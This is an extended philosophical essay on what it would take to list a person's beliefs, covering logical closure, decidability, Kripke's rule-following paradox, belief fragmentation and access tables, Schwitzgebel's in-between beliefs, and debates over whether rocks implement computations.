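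The results are worse for anyone whose beliefs conflict. Suppose one part of a man's memory contains "the office is in King Street" and another contains "the office is not in King Street". The first implies that the office is in King Street or the moon is made of cheese. Combined with the second, this implies that the moon is made of cheese. The same two steps work for any proposition, so he would believe everything, including that the moon is not made of cheese. As Schwitzgebel points out, a rule that lists only what people can derive quickly might have the same result, because the derivation is short.

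Anyone who assumed closure would therefore have to check the core for contradictions first. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered how long this would take with a truth table, which has a row for every possible combination of truth and falsehood. A table for n independent propositions has 2^n rows. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and allowed it to run for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. The computer could not finish checking a set of beliefs containing only 138 independent propositions in that time.

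If a proton is about 10^-15 metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10^-24 seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds, which is enough time for 1.9 × 10^41 rows at one row per crossing. The computer could therefore just finish a table for 137 propositions, which has 1.7 × 10^41 rows, but not one for 138, which has 3.5 × 10^41. Making the computer a million times faster would allow only about 20 more propositions.

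Truth tables are slow, and modern programs can often test far larger sets by ruling out whole blocks of rows at once. But no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every set. Such a method could exist only if two classes of problem, known as P and NP, are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the conjecture that they differ is unproved, and many regard it as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

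Cherniak concluded that people can have beliefs without drawing every valid conclusion from them. They must draw some, since otherwise knowing their beliefs wouldn't help predict what they will do, but they can miss many. Cherniak (1983) criticised philosophers, including Quine, for using an idealised picture of human memory. People are likely to notice what follows from two beliefs only if they have both in mind together, and they can keep only a few things in mind at once.

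In an example from Cherniak's book, a man called Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that he is holding a lit match, but he still uses the match to look inside a petrol tank. A list of every logical consequence of his beliefs would include the belief that he might cause an explosion, so anyone using it to predict his behaviour would expect him to blow out the match.

### Listing and deciding

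One possible reason to prefer a closed list is that a machine could generate it. Suppose Cynthia's core is a finite set of sentences in the notation of standard logic. The machine could go through all possible proofs from the core, shortest first, and print each conclusion. The printing would never end, but every consequence of the core would eventually appear.

This would not always let anyone find out whether Cynthia believed a particular proposition. As with the machine's answers about planets, no amount of waiting can show that a proposition will never appear. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Figure and Ground*, notes on a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, calls a collection "recursive" (also commonly called "decidable") if some procedure can determine in a finite time whether any given thing belongs to it. A collection is listable, or "recursively enumerable", if some procedure lists its members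 and eventually reaches each one.

If a second machine printed everything Cynthia didn't believe, we could find out whether she believed a given proposition by running both machines until one of them printed it, as one eventually would. So if a collection is listable but not decidable, no procedure can list everything outside it.

Hofstadter introduces this idea in Chapter III by comparing it to drawing, where an artist who draws a figure also fixes the shape of the background. Similarly, for some collections of numbers, it is possible to list both the members and the numbers left out. One procedure can list 4, 6, 8, 9 and the other composite numbers by multiplying smaller numbers together, and another can list the primes, which are the whole numbers above 1 that remain. But Hofstadter also reports a theorem that for some formal systems, no formal system can generate exactly the statements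 that the first one leaves out.

For example, Wolfram Science's *Undecidability and sets* explains how to list all the starting conditions from which a given computing machine eventually stops, by in effect keeping a copy of the machine running for each one. In practice, one could run the first copy for one step, then the first two for two steps, then the first three for three, and write down each starting condition when its copy stops. For some machines, no procedure can list the starting conditions from which they run forever, because the two lists together would solve the halting problem.

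In 1936, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that logical consequence has the same limitation. No procedure can determine, for every set of sentences in standard logic and every further sentence, whether that sentence follows from the set. If people believed every consequence of a stored core of beliefs, a machine could list their beliefs, but in general no machine could list the propositions they didn't believe.

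Nobody's core settles every question. Cynthia has no information about how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, so she could wait for ever without an answer appearing. If a core did settle every question, either p or its opposite would eventually appear for every p, and waiting would always work.

### Finite brains and strange sums

A real brain is finite, however, and can deal with only finitely many questions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words yields about 10^470 strings of up to 100 words, most of them gibberish. For each string, the list-maker could in principle use the physical record to work out whether Cynthia would agree to it in some specified circumstances, then enter yes or no in a table. Looking up any string in the table would take finite time, so the set of strings she would agree to is decidable, as every finite set is.

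But such a table would omit something that Cynthia seems to believe. Rules were useful partly because a single line, such as "there are fewer than n bottles for every whole number n above 4", could replace an endless series of entries. That line covers numbers far too long for her to read. If the list-maker includes it, something about Cynthia must make it the right rule, rather than another that gives the same results for every number she could ever consider.

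Saul Kripke set out the difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on an argument he found in Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". The quus of two numbers is their ordinary sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions. She could protest that she learned a general method, counting out two heaps and then counting them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

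The list-maker has more evidence than the person's past sums, because the physical record also shows how she would answer questions that nobody has asked. If she was always going to answer 125, she doesn't seem to have meant this version of quus. But the sceptic can raise the threshold so that quus differs from addition only for numbers with more than 3 billion digits. Someone who read one digit per second, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 2.5 billion digits. She would die before she finished reading the question, so her dispositions to answer would fit both functions equally well.

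Kripke also pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes. If a boy regularly forgets to carry the one, some function other than addition fits his answers perfectly, but his teacher will say that he is adding and getting it wrong. A table of his dispositions would list his answers without showing which ones are mistakes.

One reply is to ask what the woman would say if she had unlimited memory and time. Kripke objected that nobody knows how a person would behave with so much extra brain, and that she might go mad. A list-maker who assumes that the improved brain would still carry out her intention to add has already assumed that she meant addition. David Lewis thought instead that addition is a more natural function than quus, and that an interpretation should assign more natural contents when it can. This gives the answer almost everyone wants, that she meant addition. But the list-maker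 can't tell from the neurons which functions are more natural, and so has to rely on a principle about how to interpret people as well as on the record.

### Counting possible thoughts

The list-maker might also want to include thoughts a person could have, whether or not she believes them. People can easily have thoughts they would never have come up with themselves, as the purple giraffe example showed. Philosophers call thought productive because there seems to be no limit to the number of things a person can think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include the thoughts that elephants despise bowling and that 245 + 382 = 627. Philosophers also call thought systematic because the ability to have one thought usually comes with the ability to have related ones. Someone who can think that the philosopher Mengzi repudiated his rival Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi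 repudiated Mengzi.

Gareth Evans proposed a stricter version, which philosophers call the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F, she must also be able to think that a is G for every other property G she has a concept of, and that b is F for every other object b she can think about. For example, a child who can think that her father is tall and that the cat is asleep must also be able to think that her father is asleep and that the cat is tall.

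Even a small stock of concepts then produces an enormous number of thoughts. Suppose someone has names for 1,000 people and things, 100 one-place predicates such as "is tall", and 100 two-place predicates such as "admires". The one-place predicates give 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 thoughts. The two-place predicates give 1,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 100,000,000, including those in which someone admires himself. The total is 100,100,000 simple thoughts. At one per second without a break, the person would need a little over three years to think them all.

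If she can also join any two of these thoughts with "because", she can form about 10^16 more, counting those that join a thought to itself. This count treats each order as a separate thought, since "Anna left because Ben arrived" differs from "Ben arrived because Anna left". Going through all of them at the same speed would take over 300 million years.

The list-maker doesn't need to write out any of these thoughts. The 1,000 names, the 200 predicates and a few rules for combining them take up a few pages and generate the rest. This shorter list is also more informative about the person. One neighbour may have the concept of an abnormally fast heart rhythm and another the concept of a dovetail joint, although they can both think about giraffes. (It won't answer Hofstadter's question about the themes that someone could never dream of, because people keep acquiring new concepts.)

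This only works if thoughts are made of reusable parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical creature that enters one internal state, alpha, when P is true, and another, beta, which shares no parts with alpha, when P and Q are both true. If all the creature's representations were like this, each new thought would need a completely new state, and the list-maker would have to list the states one by one.

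Some animals may fall between these extremes. An insect might be able to represent that food is north of its nest but not that its nest is north of the food. Evans also allowed an exception for combinations in which the predicate doesn't suit the name, such as "Julius Caesar is a prime number". Some philosophers think that people can understand that sentence and see that it is false. A list-maker who sides with Evans would need to add rules about which names go with which predicates, and the count of 100,100,000 would fall.

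### Thoughts nobody could have

A person may be unable to think some thoughts. Some are too long, like a sentence with a billion clauses, but others might require concepts that she could never acquire. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to some feature of the world, which means that it can't form any concept that captures that feature. A monkey, for example, can't form the concept of an electron. McGinn thinks that human minds are closed in this way to whatever feature of the brain explains consciousness.

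In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor gave a more general reason to expect such limits. Any theory of the mind, even one that makes it extremely flexible, has to give it some definite structure, and it is hard to see how a mind could have a structure that didn't restrict what it can think. Cherniak made a similar argument from evolution. Human minds developed to deal with medium-sized objects in the world of hunter-gatherers, so it would be an odd coincidence if they could also understand everything about atoms and galaxies. Mathematics, writing and instruments have helped people understand far more than hunting and gathering required, so the limits are wider than one might have guessed, but there may still be limits.

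Donald Davidson questioned the idea of a completely alien way of thinking in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He argued that if nobody could translate any of a creature's noises into a familiar language, nobody would have good reason to think the noises were a language. In his view, an interpreter has to find a good deal of agreement with others to identify what they believe, and so must share many of their concepts.

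Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the example of people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk about many things, but they can't understand Gödel's theorem. If one of them adopted Davidson's argument and concluded that every genuine thought could be translated into their language, he would be wrong. Adults and nine-year-olds share most of their concepts, so the example doesn't involve a completely alien mind. But it gives us reason to think that any group of thinkers, including human beings, will be unable to understand some thoughts.

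Such thoughts are a problem for a list because every entry has to be in some language. A mother can write "my son can't yet think that inflation is slowing" because she understands inflation, even though he doesn't. But no human could write such an entry for a thought beyond all human beings, since writing it would require having the thought. If there are any thoughts of this kind, no human could complete a list of everything a person can't think.

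The same problem would arise if the mind under study had concepts that the list-maker could never acquire. The list-maker might find a state that clearly functioned as a belief and record it as "S believes whatever state 4,117 represents". The entry could be true, and might even help predict what S would do next, but no human reader could learn from it what S believed.

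## Recording the circumstances that bring a belief out

A plain yes or no can misdescribe what someone believes, even when the list-maker has the words for it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack says at once that she is the person in 23-H when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he says he knows this and can't produce the name. Recording that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H would lead readers to expect him to answer both questions, and recording that he doesn't believe it would lead them to expect him to answer neither.

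Another of their examples is a witness to a crime. At line-ups she picks out men with thin, bearded faces, but with a police artist she produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face. She is confident in both situations, so listing her as uncertain would be wrong. The list could include both "the culprit had a beard" and "the culprit had no beard". But a second witness, who picks beardless men from line-ups and helps to draw bearded ones, would get the same two entries. To tell the witnesses apart, the list has to include which situation brings out each belief.

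### Nassau Street

David Lewis described a case of his own in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton was roughly parallel to a nearby railway. He also thought that one of them ran roughly north–south and the other roughly east–west. These three beliefs can't all be true, but he had never considered them together.

Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Each fragment was consistent because it contained only one of the beliefs about direction, along with the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Keeping conflicting beliefs in separate fragments also stops a contradiction from spreading, because nothing follows from the two beliefs together.

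Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in *Inquiry* (1984). He thought a person could be in two belief states at once, each explaining what they did in a different kind of situation. The person doesn't have to switch between them, just as a man asleep in bed can be both brave at sea and timid at parties. Stalnaker added that each of a person's actions could make sense given some coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guided them all.

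### Access tables

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which list people by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contains the same information as an ordinary one, but a hacker who had only a number could find the name at once in the reverse book and might have to read hundreds of pages of the ordinary one. Elga and Rayo think that human memory also makes information available for some purposes and not for others.

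For example, many English speakers have no answer when asked for a word ending in "mt", but immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. Elga and Rayo propose describing such people with an access table. Each row lists an "elicitation condition", which is a type of situation in which the person has to choose what to say or do, and the information available to them in that situation. A simplified table for a speaker who can't answer the first question would have two rows.

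| Elicitation condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for an English word ending in "mt" | Nothing that answers the question |
| Someone asks whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" | "Dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt" |

When the speaker solves the puzzle, the information in the second row becomes available in the first row too. Elga and Rayo think some "aha" moments consist largely of this kind of change. They doubt that the speaker also learns anything new, though they acknowledge that other philosophers disagree.

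The conditions can also differ in how the person has to respond. One patient with brain damage could not describe the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but she had no trouble posting the card through the slot. Healthy people show similar gaps. Every competent cyclist typically starts a right turn by steering left, yet most would say the opposite if they had to explain how to turn, so their tables need one row for riding and another for explaining.

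An access table has much the same form as Hofstadter's probabilistic catalogue, since both pair broadly described circumstances with what is in a person's mind in those circumstances. Elga and Rayo's 2019 paper, published 40 years after *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doesn't cite Hofstadter, and its main inspiration is Stalnaker.

Hofstadter wanted to record the probability that a belief will arise in given circumstances. The rows in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) also contain probabilities, but these measure how confident the person is. A full catalogue would need both, because a woman might have only a 10% chance of remembering a colleague's name when they meet in the street and still be certain of it whenever she does remember.

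Confidence is also an awkward measure of what someone can call to mind. In the 2021 paper, the row for a speaker stuck on the puzzle gives a low probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling. But the speaker doesn't doubt that it is, and just hasn't thought of the word.

A finished access table still isn't a list of beliefs. Elga and Rayo suggest saying that someone believes something if their table predicts enough of the actions and reactions that people associate with believing it. They don't specify how much is enough, and they doubt that any simple rule would capture the connection. They consider the rule that a person believes whatever appears in at least one row, but they don't endorse it.

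### Obvious steps within a row

Critics have objected that a single row can contain too much. On Elga and Rayo's account, the probabilities in each row have to be coherent, so if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose A obviously implies B and B obviously implies C, but it is hard to see that A implies C. If a student can see both obvious steps in the same situation, the row for that situation must make B at least as probable as A, and C at least as probable as B, so C is also at least as probable as A. The row therefore includes the connection between A and C, even though the student could not answer a question about it.

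Elga and Rayo hoped to avoid this by putting the steps in different rows, since people attend to only a few sentences at a time. In *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* (2023), Bjerring and Tang object that this won't work if a person can answer questions about both steps in the same situation. Soysal (2022) similarly points out that a chess player can have the rules and the position in mind together and still not see the winning move.

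*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that some of these failures come from how the brain processes information and don't require divided beliefs. Its example is a machine that Stalnaker described. One component determines whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. Together, their states settle whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't use that information without a third component that compares the other two. Without the third component, the machine lacks a connection but contains no inconsistency. A blank row in someone's table could come from divided beliefs or from how the brain processes information, so a list-maker with a physical record would have to examine how the parts of the brain are connected as well as what each part contains.

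### Juliet and Ben

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes a clever comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it, and her bias affects her marking. Schwitzgebel also describes Ben, who reads an email announcing that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. He realises straight away that he needs another route, but he drives towards the bridge as usual the next morning and again the day after.

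Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. He calls such cases "in-between". They are like a computer that runs well except just after printing. Its owner can call it stable when his son wants to play games on a plane, and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful general description would include the conditions under which it crashes. Similarly, someone predicting what Juliet will say in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a black student she has treated unfairly can rightly say that she doesn't.

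One alternative is that Juliet switches between two beliefs. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves unclear what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She might also have a racist reaction while telling herself that the races are equal. Another alternative is that she believes both. Schwitzgebel finds this confusing unless we specify in which respects she acts on each belief, and once we have done that, he sees nothing to gain from saying that she believes both.

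Schwitzgebel goes further in a 2002 paper, quoted in Moore and Botterill's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023). Once we have described all of a person's relevant dispositions, he wrote, "There are no further facts to report." If so, a list-maker who has recorded how Juliet would act, feel and reason in each kind of situation has nothing left to record about whether she holds the belief, even without writing "yes" or "no".

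### What is in storage

Representationalists think there is more to find out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that a person can store contradictory beliefs in separate parts of memory. Juliet would then have an egalitarian belief, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and a racist one, which affects her less deliberate behaviour. On this view, saying that she believes both is informative because it describes how her memory is organised.

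Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also complain that Elga and Rayo's kind of fragmentation restates people's behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo do mean their tables to be neutral about what is inside the head, so that one table could describe two creatures with very different brains. This helps in comparing creatures, but someone who starts from a brain to list beliefs still has to find out which parts of it produce each row.

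Moore and Botterill think that Schwitzgebel's examples have different explanations. A man trying to remember the name of an old friend, Konstantin, after 20 years may have it stored but find it hard to retrieve. They think Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has contradictory beliefs. They explain the cases of Ben and Juliet by a conflict between a conscious belief and unconscious processing, and compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in some area but can still walk around objects there.

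Representationalists therefore disagree about what someone listing Juliet's beliefs would find in her brain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect two beliefs, while Moore and Botterill expect one belief and a different kind of state that also carries information. (Their Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful, but responds more favourably to pictures of conventional white beauty.) Moore and Botterill also accept that even when we know what a person has stored, there may be no clear answer to what they "really" believe.

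They agree with Schwitzgebel on that point, so the remaining dispute is whether a description of someone's beliefs should include facts about storage. Those facts could matter in practice. If one person's bias comes from a stored belief and another's from a habit, evidence might correct the first but not the second. Schwitzgebel could reply that the two people then differ in how they are disposed to respond to evidence, and that his description would include this difference.

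Moore and Botterill's second objection applies to ordinary beliefs too. People's actions depend on all their attitudes together, so no single belief has its own pattern of behaviour. Most people who thought that a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates believed this of his cup and drank from it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. It is even harder to say how a person who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will typically behave.

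Schwitzgebel's patterns include feelings and inferences as well as actions, and they hold only if other things are equal. Moore and Botterill reply that most beliefs have no typical pattern to which there could be exceptions. When a belief does have one, as with the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the pattern comes from widely shared tastes. This is a good reason not to define a belief by what people who hold it usually do. It is less of a problem for access tables, which contain information and predict actions only in combination with a person's desires. "The cup contains hemlock" can go into Socrates' table as long as his reasons for drinking it are recorded too.

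### Which circumstances to include

A table's usefulness depends on how finely it divides situations. A row for "someone asks about the neighbours" would be too broad for Jack, because it would cover both the question he can answer and the one he can't. But separate rows for every detail would be useless. If the list-maker distinguished 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it was raining or whether the questioner had a beard, a single question would need 2^20 (1,048,576) rows, and nearly all of them would have the same entry.

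Elga and Rayo say that the divisions should be fine enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They offer no formula for this balance. They also leave open whether each person has one correct table or whether a table is a model, to be judged by how useful it is. If it is a model, two list-makers could divide Jack's situations differently without either being wrong.

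The list-maker must also decide whether to count unusual situations. Schwitzgebel discusses the related problem of when to excuse someone for not behaving as a believer would. If a man knows the ice is thin but doesn't warn the other skaters because he is having a seizure, his silence doesn't count against his believing it. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is that we shouldn't treat a condition as an excuse if doing so would make the description of the person's beliefs less useful.

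This rule gives sensible answers about drugs. A patient coming round from an anaesthetic may be unable to name her own daughter, but she still has a belief about the name. The list-maker can disregard the anaesthetic's effect because it is rare and soon wears off. But suppose a man drinks every evening and becomes convinced, after the third glass, that his brother cheated him. If the list-maker disregarded the effect of the drink, the list would be a poor guide to how the man behaves in the evenings. A separate row for the evenings would make the list more useful to his wife, though his employer might never need it.

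Hypnosis and persuasion raise a different problem, because they can supply the belief they seem to bring out. Suppose a hypnotist tells a woman that the stranger beside her is a spy, and she edges away from him. Her reaction reflects what the hypnotist said and is weak evidence of what she thought of the stranger before. An hour with a skilled advocate could also lead many people to accept things they had never considered. A table with a row for every possible advocate would therefore contain many opinions the person had never held.

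### Revealing a belief or creating one

Elga and Rayo use a test for whether someone had information all along. If a friend had said before the puzzle that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", the speaker might have thought "I knew that already". This suggests that the question about "dreamt" only reveals what the speaker already knew. By contrast, few people would say they already knew that 112 was not divisible by 3.

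However, people can be wrong about what they already thought, as the students who changed their minds about busing were. If someone had put the case against busing to them again, many would presumably have said they had always agreed with it. The test would therefore count their opposition as a belief they held before the discussion, even though the discussion had created it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest timing the answers. Other things being equal, inferring something should take longer than retrieving it from memory, so a quick answer is evidence that the person had already stored it. But the man trying to remember Konstantin's name may need half a minute to retrieve something he has known for decades, and someone who knows the rule can work out almost at once that 112 is not divisible by 3. A list-maker who relied on timing would misclassify both answers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum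 recognise that some stored items are harder to retrieve than others, but the time alone doesn't show whether a slow answer came from a hard search or from an inference.

Elga and Rayo argue that the problem remains even if Jack has no belief about Beatrice Ogden's apartment until somebody mentions her, and the question always creates the belief. Something about Jack before the question must still explain why he answers so quickly. If that something is a memory, a description of his mind has to include the memory and the questions that will bring it back. The result is another access table, with "memory" in place of "belief".

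Some states are too brief to classify clearly as beliefs. Schwitzgebel imagines meeting a man called Jerry at a party and forgetting his name within a minute. Whether it is true, as they shake hands, that he would give the right name if asked in the hotel lobby depends on how we imagine him there. He would if the name were still fresh in his mind, but not if he were in his normal state. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a definite fact about whether he believes, during the handshake, that the man's name is Jerry. The same goes for the hypnotised woman if her suspicion of the stranger lasts only as long as the trance.

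With a complete access table, the list-maker could apply the test that the loud dinner guest failed, which is whether the information also guides the person in situations that don't supply it. His wife's question created a belief. But someone who is stuck on the "mt" puzzle can still spell "dreamt" correctly in an essay, so the question about "dreamt" reveals something they already had. For the students, the list-maker would need a table from before the discussion. Most of the relevant rows for those who supported busing would presumably show them favouring it.

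An experimenter who can only ask questions will struggle to fill in such a table, because asking one question may change the answers in other rows. Someone who has just agreed that "dreamt" ends in "mt" will have an answer ready when asked for a word with that ending. With a complete physical record, the list-maker could work out the response to each question from the same starting state.

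## Grouping physical states into higher-level ones

Listing a mind's beliefs from its neurons requires treating many different physical states as the same higher-level state. No designer left a rule for grouping them, so the question is whether a brain's own behaviour can make one grouping right and another wrong.

### Four states, two groups

A simple example is a machine with four states. At each tick, state 1 changes to 3, state 2 changes to 4, and states 3 and 4 both change to 1. Someone who wants a simpler description might sort the states into two pairs, in one of three ways.

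| Grouping | What follows the first pair | What follows the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | Always {3,4} | Always {1,2} |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | Always {1,3} | {2,4} after state 2, {1,3} after state 4 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | {2,3} after state 1, {1,4} after state 4 | Always {1,4} |

Scientists call this kind of simplification coarse-graining. Only the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} give a definite higher-level rule, which is that they alternate. Anyone who knows which pair the machine is in can predict the next pair without knowing the exact state. With {1,3} and {2,4}, the best available rule is probabilistic, as with Hofstadter's Crab. A machine in {2,4} leaves that pair if it is in state 4 but not if it is in state 2, so the chance of its leaving depends on how often it is in each state.

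The machine's behaviour therefore rules out some groupings but leaves more than one. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways if the groups can be any size, and six of those give a definite rule. Two of the six are trivial, because one puts all the states together and the other keeps them all apart. Another groups 1, 3 and 4 together and leaves 2 on its own, with the rule that the machine is always in the larger group after the first tick. This rule is just as true as the rule that {1,2} and {3,4} alternate. A machine with 20 states has more than 50 trillion possible groupings, and a brain has vastly more.

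Even a successful grouping does not specify what the higher-level states represent. The alternating pairs might stand for day and night, two players taking turns, or nothing, and the rule would be the same in each case.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Some philosophers have argued that a system's behaviour rules out almost no account of what it computes. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them, like the four-state machine. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object runs every automaton of this simple kind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets out the proof and replies to it.

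Putnam groups the physical states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 so that they match an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so no two minutes share a state. Putnam puts the states from minutes one, three, five and seven into group a, and those from minutes two, four and six into group b. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a while the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other automaton, because Putnam can group the rock's states by whichever state the automaton is in during each minute.

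If this is enough for running a program, the rock runs every program that anyone might propose as the source of a brain's beliefs. Either the rock has those beliefs too, or having beliefs takes more than running the right program. Putnam concluded that theories of the mind can't rest on computation.

John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He suggested that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar if someone matched the wall's states to the program's in the right way. In his view, physics alone doesn't make anything a computer. A voltage is there whether or not anyone is looking, but it counts as a 1 only because someone interprets it that way. If Searle is right, a list of beliefs based on the brain's "program" would depend partly on whoever wrote the list.

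### Clocks, dials and separate parts

Chalmers objects that Putnam's grouping covers only what happened in those seven minutes. To run the automaton, the rock would have to go from a to b no matter how it got into a. If someone had opened a window at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. An automaton can also have states that it doesn't visit on a particular run, and Putnam's method doesn't match them to anything in the rock.

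If the four-state machine starts in state 1, it alternates between states 1 and 3 forever, so even the groups {1,4} and {2,3} alternate perfectly on that run. That grouping fails only because of what the machine would do from state 4.

However, Chalmers then shows that both requirements are easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which runs through its own series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Grouping the rock's states by clock reading makes the sequence reliable. The unused dial settings supply extra states to match the parts of the automaton this run doesn't reach. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no input.

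Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Each follows a fixed path from its starting state and eventually repeats. A videotape of someone's life also goes through a fixed sequence, but unlike the person, it couldn't have responded differently if events had been different.

The next state of an automaton with inputs depends on both its current state and the input. Chalmers finds that a system can fairly easily count as running even this kind of automaton without doing the computation. He compares two machines that print 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If the simple machine also has a dial and a memory that records every input, each series of inputs leaves the memory in a different state. Someone can then match that state to the one the prime-testing machine would have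 reached. On this definition, the simple machine runs the prime test without doing any arithmetic.

He solves this by requiring a state with parts that can vary independently. The state of a "combinatorial state automaton" is made up of several values, as a chess position consists of what is on each square. Its rule specifies how each value depends on the earlier ones. A physical system runs the automaton only if each value belongs to a separate region of the system and the rule holds for every combination of values. With 100 parts that can each be on or off, the rule must hold for about 10^30 combinations, nearly all of which will never occur, and a rock would not meet this condition.

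A fake is still conceivable if every part keeps a record of all the parts at every step. But with three parts, such a system would triple in size at each step, growing to about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude it anyway, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. Some computers move a stored value around as space becomes free, so the value has no region of its own. Hofstadter's symbols would also fail the requirement, because they overlap and one neuron can belong to several of them. Chalmers suggests finding a more detailed automaton that meets the requirement, then relating the looser description to it mathematically. In a brain, the detailed automaton might describe neurons, but someone would still have to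 work out how the symbols relate to them.

His reply defeats the claim that every object runs every program, but he accepts that most systems run more than one automaton and that an observer can choose which to describe. He thinks a powerful enough computer running two complex AI programs might have two minds. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that, under all the available theories of what it takes to run a program, a single system can run several complex automata at once. If running the right program is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds, and each would need its own list of beliefs.

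Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton executing a program. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a mind depends only on what actually happens inside a system. It is less of a problem for beliefs, because what a person would do in other circumstances is part of the evidence for what they believe. For example, a skater who believes the ice is thin would turn back if it cracked, even if it never does.

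### Patterns that save work

One could also object that Putnam's groups are unnatural, since the rock's states at 12:00 and 12:02 needn't have anything in common. Chalmers doubts that anyone can distinguish natural from unnatural groupings objectively enough to settle the matter. But we can measure how much a description saves.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) begins with six pictures, labelled A to F. A program made each one by printing ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, and adding random errors. The bars are obvious in picture D, where 1% of the dots are wrong, but no trace of them remains in picture F, where half are wrong.

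Anyone can send one of these pictures dot by dot, using 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. It may be quicker to describe the bars and then specify which dots don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the raw data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He doesn't calculate the lengths, but information theory provides a formula. If a share p of the dots is wrong, specifying the wrong ones takes about

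900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Picture | Dots that are wrong | Bits needed to specify them |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 |
| B | 10% | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 |
| E | 33% | 823 |
| F | 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars adds a few dozen bits. The bars are therefore a real pattern in every picture except F, although they save very few bits in E. Calling the pictures "A" and "B" doesn't count as a shorter description, because a general system would need names for all 2^900 possible pictures, and most of those names would take about as many bits as the pictures.

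Whether a shorter description exists is a matter of fact, but no procedure can settle the question for every set of data, for reasons related to the halting problem.

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it was. Otherwise, it will be off. For example, a row of three cells that are on becomes a column at the next tick. The middle cell has two neighbours on and stays on, while the end cells have only one each and go off. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three neighbours on, so they come on.

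One arrangement of five lit cells, called a glider, changes shape and reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. No cell has moved, but people who watch the game soon talk about gliders that travel across the grid and "eaters" that destroy them. This lets them predict what will happen without calculating every cell, though less reliably, because a stray lit cell can break up a glider.

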